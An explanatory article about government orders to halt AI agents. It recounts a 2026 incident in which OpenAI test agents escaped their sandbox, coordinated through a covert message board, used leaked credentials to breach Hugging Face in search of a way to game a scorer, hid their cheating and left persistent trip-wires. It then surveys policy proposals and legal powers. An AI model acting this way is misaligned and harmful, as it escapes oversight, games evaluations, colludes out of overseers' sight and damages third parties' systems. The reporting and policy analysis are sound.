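# Government orders to halt AI agents while an incident is investigated

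## AI agents, the July 2026 breach and what a halt could mean

A halt order is a binding government instruction to temporarily stop or restrict an AI model, an AI service or a class of AI agents, much as an aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft while investigators find out why one crashed. The idea became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of the danger, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

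Some people who ask for a halt want a way to switch off one misbehaving system, while others want companies to stop building new systems. Telling these demands apart takes some knowledge of how agents work and of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### What an agent is and where it runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can browse the web, run code or log in to services with little or no human direction. The model writes an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done or its budget runs out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, agents in its research environment could have a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages.

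An AI agent usually operates in two places. The model runs in one, a process called inference, which for large commercial models happens on servers that the developer owns or rents. The agent acts in the other, which may be a customer's laptop, a machine in a commercial cloud or a closed test environment. For example, in its guidance for outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks that a test environment have only one outside connection by default, to the model's programming interface. Cutting that connection stops the agent, because nothing remains to choose its next action.

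With an open-weight model, the two places can be a single machine. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer, who then cannot shut it off. Hugging Face ran one such model, GLM-5.2, on its own hardware when it investigated the breach.

Agent traffic consists of the requests that agents send over networks to websites, programming interfaces and other systems. Much of it looks like other traffic. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*, drawing on Axios reporting, describes agents that log in to bank accounts with the account holder's permission and password, against most banks' guidelines, and agents that have contacted bank call centres. Investigators who traced OpenAI's agents across public websites also had no label identifying the agents' traffic. According to The Express Tribune (2026), they matched usernames and identical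 strings of data, and traced some of the activity to network addresses associated with Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a safeguarded form, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the most that the models could do, OpenAI left off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the models away from outside systems. The sandbox had no direct access to the internet, but it was linked to Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally so that agents could fetch software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

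Agents had been misusing that link since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More notes followed, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board. By 26 May some of them had also used Artifactory to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for the response did not at that point understand that the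 message board existed or what it meant.

By 8 July agents had found another way through Artifactory to the internet and had set up a new message board. On 9 July one of them took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and the agents then used it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The intrusion into Hugging Face itself began on 11 July, when agents uploaded a dataset designed to extract internal secrets from the company's servers. Later that day they ran their own commands on those servers. They took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. On 13 July they reached Hugging Face's source code and changed a private repository, but the change did not go into use.

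Hugging Face's own dates fit this account. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The timeline starts earlier because Hugging Face included the stage in which the agent worked through other parties' systems (and 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California). The company's first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), dates the spread through its clusters to a weekend, which matches Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to a related test called CyberGym. OpenAI lists more activity in Hugging Face's own systems,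 where agents ran code on 41 production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials for systems including cloud accounts and the staff messaging platform.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. When it published its notice on 16 July, it could not name the model behind them. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI had an internal alert about a different problem: agents had been moving through its research network and had gained administrator control of a cluster there. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. This linked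 OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the link the following day.

Between 16 and 20 July the attack was public knowledge, but no government could have sent a halt order to the right company, because OpenAI itself did not know its agents were responsible. The intrusion into Hugging Face was already over by then. A halt that week would still have achieved something, since the agents were active in OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

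The number of agents involved became clear only in late August. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not give a number in its own report, but it called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on the test. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and worked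 from more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Their remit did not cover the misuse of Artifactory in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

Wijk and colleagues also disagree with the first accounts of the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's July disclosure gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the secret codes that counted as answers but had no way to fool the automatic scorer. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer in use made no such check, so the operation could not have raised any score. It also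 explains why so many agents were looking for a workaround. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never yielded a correct answer from any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

Nobody ordered these agents to stop during the attack, but many stopped when their runs ended. By the morning of 12 July a large number had finished, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell markedly. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to these runs ending and partly to the lack of useful findings about the scorer, so it is at best suggestive evidence that ending inference ends an attack. They also found that some agents had set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information back to the board after the agents themselves had stopped running, so ending an agent's run does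 not necessarily end everything it has started.

### The incidents that followed

The breach might have been dismissed as a one-off if other companies had not looked for similar incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left it open, so they did not have to escape from the test environment. Meta then disclosed, in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, that one of its models had hacked another company, also after a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta's chief executive about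 the case, dates the disclosure to 5 August and names the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

In September, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, relayed the discovery that OpenAI agents on a web research test had spent weeks trading thousands of messages through public wikis. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had bypassed the access limits on a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, according to a Russian-language report, The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, described in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), agents took public information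 from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The evaluator Transluce reported a more hostile incident, in which agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Neither agency found any sign that non-public information had leaked or that its systems had been harmed.

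These cases vary widely in severity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still ranks the Hugging Face breach as the most severe. As far as the companies have explained them, they all arose during training and testing, not in products that customers were using. A halt aimed at products could therefore miss the activity that prompted the calls for a halt.

### Five things a halt could stop

A halt could stop one model, one developer's service, agents' access to one class of systems, all agent traffic, or the development of new models. One test of each option is whether it would have reached the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the July breach.

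Stopping one model is the narrowest measure. The developer ends inference, and every agent built on that model stops, wherever its tools are. OpenAI had voluntarily done this to the internal research model by 25 July. But an order that named a single model could be too narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also taken part in the breach, and on 19 July agents running on another internal model used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Four days after OpenAI stopped the research model, it found and shut down another version from the same family. An order could also affect the wrong people, because a halt on "GPT-5.6 Sol" would cut off paying customers. Their version had safeguards that the test version lacked, and OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the attack.

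A halt on one developer's service would cut off everything the company offers to the public, including agents that other businesses have built on its programming interface. This would be far more disruptive for customers, but it would not have affected the July agents, which ran in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI's products kept working normally throughout. To halt such agents, an order would also have to cover the developer's internal use of its models.

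The restriction can instead apply to the systems that agents try to enter. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has announced a ban on outside AI agents entering customer accounts, Common Dreams reports. His ban covers only one company's systems, but a government could impose the same rule on all banks, or on another class of systems such as hospitals. Models would keep running and agents would carry on with other work. The main weakness of such a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. Banks already struggle to tell whether a customer has authorised what an agent does in an account, and the July agents got into Hugging Face with the help of real users' credentials. The ban would also work only for operators who are willing to obey it and whose agents stay within set limits, and the July agents had already crossed one boundary.

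Stopping all agent traffic would go much further. It would apply to every developer and customer at once, to programs that organize calendars as well as those that probe networks, and to open-weight models on private machines that no company controls. In principle, it would have covered both the July agents and the agents that Hugging Face was using to investigate them. No bill or official order known by early December 2026 would stop all agent traffic.

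Unlike a halt on agents, a development pause stops the training or building of new models and leaves released ones running. A moratorium is a temporary government ban on a whole activity, rather than on one company or model. Halting agents and pausing development are easy to confuse. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the news about agents in bank accounts with "Pause AI NOW!", but the bill he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the month before would pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Under the bill as described, agents already operating in the banks could keep running.

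The effect of a halt also depends on whether "development" includes testing. The breach came out of a test of an existing model, so a ban on training alone would not have stopped the test if imposed in July. The same ban in mid-May, when agents in training runs were first using Artifactory to talk to one another, might have prevented the breach, because the internal research model was trained while that message board was open. Companies' own pauses have covered different activities. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, while Anthropic, after its own incidents, suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and some of the riskier parts of their training.

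## Who has called for a halt, and what each call would stop

Public demands since the breach have varied as much as the companies' own pauses. Some would have stopped nothing, some would shut down a single model, and the broadest would halt the building of advanced AI across the United States. As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have asked for a national security order or a moratorium aimed at agent traffic. A few slogans suggest otherwise, so the exact wording of each request and whom it was addressed to both matter.

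### An investigation, and tests before release

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, fifteen people, most of them from policy and AI safety groups, wrote to President Donald Trump (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They called the breach a "warning shot" and urged the administration to open an investigation, supported by independent auditors. Investigators would establish how the breach happened and how to prevent another, and judge whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate.

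The letter's signatories wanted an investigation, but they did not ask the government to stop a model, suspend OpenAI's tests or restrict agents while it was under way. They credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently. They hoped the findings would support later executive action, including rules on what companies must reveal about their internal models and on evaluation before deployment.

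Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release. He then cited the breach as proof that such testing was needed, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Humans First, a conservative campaign group, had gone further in May, two months before the breach. It organised a letter to Trump from Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and more than 60 other Trump allies. They wanted an executive order requiring testing and government approval before a company deploys an advanced model, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. They compared this with aircraft certification and existing controls on nuclear material, according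 to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

An approval requirement can block a model only at release. The research model behind much of the July attack was never going to be released, so the requirement would not have applied to it.

Bannon, who shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders in mid-September, wants AI development to slow down while the government writes rules. He also called for immediate executive action, but he does not want to halt American AI development, according to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). When he told NPR "I want to shut it down", he was talking about China, which he would cut off from US technology to give Washington time to set up a regulator.

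### A power to shut down single systems

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, the first call on this list that could stop a system already running. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a private company to shut down an AI model or tool when the company loses control of it, according to the German broadcaster DW. The act would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down.

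The two men were asking for a power to use in future emergencies. Lieu has stressed that it is not meant to slow the industry. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he said on 6 August, in an interview reported in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He compared the bill to crash testing for cars and said that if a finished model turns out to have a catastrophic flaw, somebody must be able to turn it off.

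Lieu also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. The power to order a halt would therefore not cover an agent built on a downloaded copy of one. Once a company has put such a model on the internet, people can change it however they like, so there is little point in asking the company to fix it. Lieu called this a difficult problem and left open the possibility of adding these models to the bill's alert system later. He wants Congress to pass the bill this year because closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are already hacking other companies.

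A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would combine independent audits of AI companies with government power to step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Trahan as saying that, unlike current policy, "it doesn't work on the voluntary system". Like Lieu and Moran, she and Obernolte would have the government act against a particular model and leave the rest of the industry running.

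### Agents in bank accounts

The demand that came closest to covering agent traffic was Sanders's social media post of 22 October, which ended with "Pause AI NOW!" He wrote that "We cannot allow AI agents to go into your bank account" and act there without authorisation.

Common Dreams reported Sanders's post as a renewal of his earlier call to pause AI development. He did not ask for every agent in the country to be switched off, and he did not propose an order to the banks or to the companies whose agents were logging in.

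Other politicians who reacted that day did not call for a halt either. Warner promoted his AI AGENT Act, which would set federal rules for agents that act on people's behalf, and said that agents using someone's bank account or credit card should owe that person duties like those of a trustee. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican who has opposed the administration's efforts to keep states from regulating AI, argued that one victim of a rogue agent might get the money back from the AI company, but that if agents emptied millions of accounts, the company would go bankrupt first.

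Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, responded in Common Dreams to Sanders's plans for a ban. He argued that Congress should regulate an agent's authority, meaning its permission to log in to systems, run code, spend money or change infrastructure. A program that summarises memos would face light rules, while an agent with access to payroll or cloud servers would need limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to shut it down.

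Tsipursky mainly argues that an agent's authority is easier to observe than its intelligence. An agent either can or cannot reach a protected database, whereas companies could spend years disputing whether a model counts as superintelligent. The July breach only partly supports him, because those agents went well beyond the authority OpenAI had given them. A rule about permissions would therefore have needed much better enforcement than OpenAI's. Such a rule would also set permanent limits while letting most agent traffic continue.

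### The Sanders and Casar bill

The widest formal proposal is the bill that Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, when it still had no bill number. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the July breach and the hacks that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged. It also quotes the companies' earlier promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to such commitments.

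The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Development of the most advanced AI systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules, Scripps News reports. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also have to get a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators.

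The pause would end when the government had set up a cabinet department, not when investigators had explained an incident or a company had repaired a fault. Setting up the department could take years, so this is a very different measure from an emergency stop.

The permanent ban covers the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the first announcement, defined this to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the wording had narrowed to systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it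 performs on other tasks. Opponents could have argued that the first wording already described models on sale, which is harder to argue about the second.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". That is a fair description of the pause, but it is less certain for the ban, which also covers systems with what he called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion would be easy to meet if regulators read it literally. The July agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out, and customers already had a safeguarded version of one of the models involved.

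The same part of the bill might also have covered the July agents. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The department could then act against an internal research model during testing, if it knew about the attack.

Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders says he modelled these penalties on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory US pause before such an agreement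 exists.

Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed it in statements that the Associated Press obtained. The same AP story, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and had signed both the Humans First letter and the coalition letter of 30 July, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but said that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

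### Marches and walkouts

Protesters have used the broadest language, and their demands also concern development. About 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face, which the marchers could not have known about. The organisers, a group called Stop the AI Race, had one demand, reported in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). They wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause the development of frontier (most advanced) models if every other major company credibly did the same. They did not call for a government order.

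A smaller march in San Francisco on 17 September ended at city hall, where protesters urged the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*. None of the other campaigns came as close to asking for emergency powers. The measures the marchers described were a global treaty and a pause in developing more powerful systems until stronger safeguards and international rules exist. A city's emergency declaration would be an unusual way to pursue either.

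The "Freeze AI Now" walkouts of 20 October took place in cities across the country. In Boston, where students from MIT, Harvard and other universities planned to join, organisers called for a national freeze on AI development and more public say in how companies build the technology, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). John Henry Williams, who organised the Denver rally, said "We are demanding a freeze on AI" and then asked for a statewide moratorium and rules on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Williams did not mention agents in his quoted remarks, and part of his speech was about keeping data centres out of Colorado, so it would be a stretch to count him as an advocate of halting agent traffic, even though a literal freeze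 on AI would stop agents too.

### Slowing the building of new models

A petition by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

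The signatories mainly feared that AI models which help design their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them, a different worry from the one the breach had raised. AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, but no company can easily slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The signatories therefore wanted a way to check that everybody was slowing down together, should that become necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Tools for verifying a slowdown would do nothing about an agent that is already loose on a network.

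OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but said in a podcast interview the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society time to adapt, according to Euronews (2026). In September, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation with a public warning, Amodei called for slower development of more powerful models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, NPR reports. On 23 September, hours after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the heads of two leading AI companies told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on global safety rules.

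By then the industry's leaders and Sanders all wanted new models to arrive more slowly, but they disagreed about whether companies should be forced to slow down. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Bannon distrusts the executives because he suspects that the largest companies want rules that would protect them from competitors and shift financial risk onto the public.

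### The White House position

Trump rejected all of these calls through September. On 21 September he posted, "I'm not going to stifle Growth" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The next day he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", although he was using that word as a new name for AI in general. His main argument is that whichever country wins in AI wins overall, that the United States is ahead, and that a slowdown would give its lead to China.

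David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had drawn a similar lesson from the breach. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only after the safeguards on a commercial frontier model blocked its investigation because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Sacks argued that such safety restrictions put American models at a competitive disadvantage, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). He was talking about built-in safeguards, but the same concern applies to a halt order, which could leave victims dependent on foreign models if it stopped American ones during an attack.

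Trump has said that the only guardrail necessary is a "smart president", but he also said that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to", without explaining under what authority or at what point. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make companies liable for what they build, and he accused the AI companies of seeking an exemption. Former president Barack Obama answered this argument in September, saying that the country does not leave the safety of airlines or drugs to lawsuits. Liability can also do little during an attack, since courts award damages afterwards.

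The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements for getting advance warning of new models. Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Johnson reports that the government later made an unpublished agreement with the leading companies on testing before release.

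After the breach, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, another signatory of the coalition letter, responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the breach should end the illusion that such initiatives are enough.

The administration has been more willing to intervene than Trump's speeches suggest. By the end of July, export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Trump objects to standing rules and to a general slowdown, but those objections don't rule out government action against a single company.

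## Legal powers that already exist in the United States and the European Union

No US federal statute was written for halting AI agents, so an official who wanted to stop them today would have to use a power that Congress created for exports, foreign sanctions, wartime production or telephone networks. Most of these powers are much better suited to foreign threats than to the July breach, which began inside an American company. European Union law lets regulators take an AI model off the market, but there is dispute over whether it covers a model that is still being tested.

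### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or technology. Commerce can do this with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. In June 2026, Commerce sent one to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline for all users. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

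The Commerce Department had used such letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese buyers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A public rule often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

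The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the act headed, in the US Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. It requires the president to lead a review across government departments, with a period for public comment, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce then controls the technologies on the resulting list. It may also impose temporary controls, for instance by telling a company that it needs a licence for an export, according to the text of the section on the legal reference site LegalFix. That provision fits an is-informed letter, but the section applies it only to technology that the review has identified. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from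 Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, asked Commerce whether it had followed this process and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process.

The other ground is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation to control access by every foreign person.

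On either ground, the act controls exports and releases to foreign persons but does not let Commerce stop Americans from using an American model. Anthropic cut off its American customers only because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. A company that could might obey a similar letter while keeping its agents running for US citizens and permanent residents. In July, a letter naming OpenAI's research model would have kept foreign employees from using it, but their American colleagues could have continued the test.

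A letter could still widely disrupt agents that customers build on a commercial model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses may also have to block internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a controlled model, if foreign staff or contractors can use the model through them.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might claim to control: the model's weights (its parameters), its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave the developer's servers when a customer sends a request. Outputs might qualify if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign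 access is harder to defend, because Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous outputs, which the company denied.

The US Commerce Department's own advisory opinions weaken the case that existing export controls cover remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as evidence that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to control remote access.

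The government's most plausible reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities this way, granting access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a compiled program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The comparison is strong, although the regulators who wrote that exception did not have distillation in mind.

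No court has had to rule quickly on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which removed much of the reason for a ruling.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, gives the president wider powers. But he must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). He can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an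 interest. He can also block such transactions "during the pendency of an investigation", which is very close to halting AI agents while an incident is investigated.

In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. They reasoned that Congress grants taxing powers expressly, and that none of the other powers in the act's list raises revenue. An order forbidding dealings with an AI service would be easier to defend than a tariff, since the list expressly includes the power to prohibit. But the majority also described the whole list as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a description that does not fit an American company testing its own model at home.

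Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress for measures of extraordinary economic or political significance. He saw no exception for emergency statutes. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. A president who tried to stop every AI agent under a general clause would still face the same objection.

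IEEPA would be more useful if a foreign intelligence service hijacked an American company's agents. The president could plausibly declare an emergency and cut off foreign customers, much as the Treasury already bars the supply of some cloud services to Russia. Nothing in the published investigations of the July breach points to a substantial foreign source.

IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that AI models and their outputs may qualify too, and Legion LegalTech has made this argument to the court.

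Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, applies IEEPA to the technology supply chain. Commerce can use it to prohibit deals in technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024, Commerce used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could use the same power against a Chinese company's agent service, but it could not treat OpenAI or Anthropic as a foreign adversary's supplier, so the order would be little help against the agents behind the summer's incidents.

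### Wartime production and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies directly to American companies and doesn't require a foreign threat. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. But Congress wrote the act to secure production, and an order to stop running a model is hard to describe as either a priority order or an allocation. A president might try to halt the model by allocating a laboratory's computing capacity to other users, but the company would have a good argument that Congress never authorised a shutdown this way.

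The act is better suited to the investigation itself. The government can use it to demand records, require reports and inspect premises when it needs information for national defence. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 order to make developers report the training of very powerful models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a new one while the act remains in force. Most of the act is temporary and lapses unless Congress renews it.

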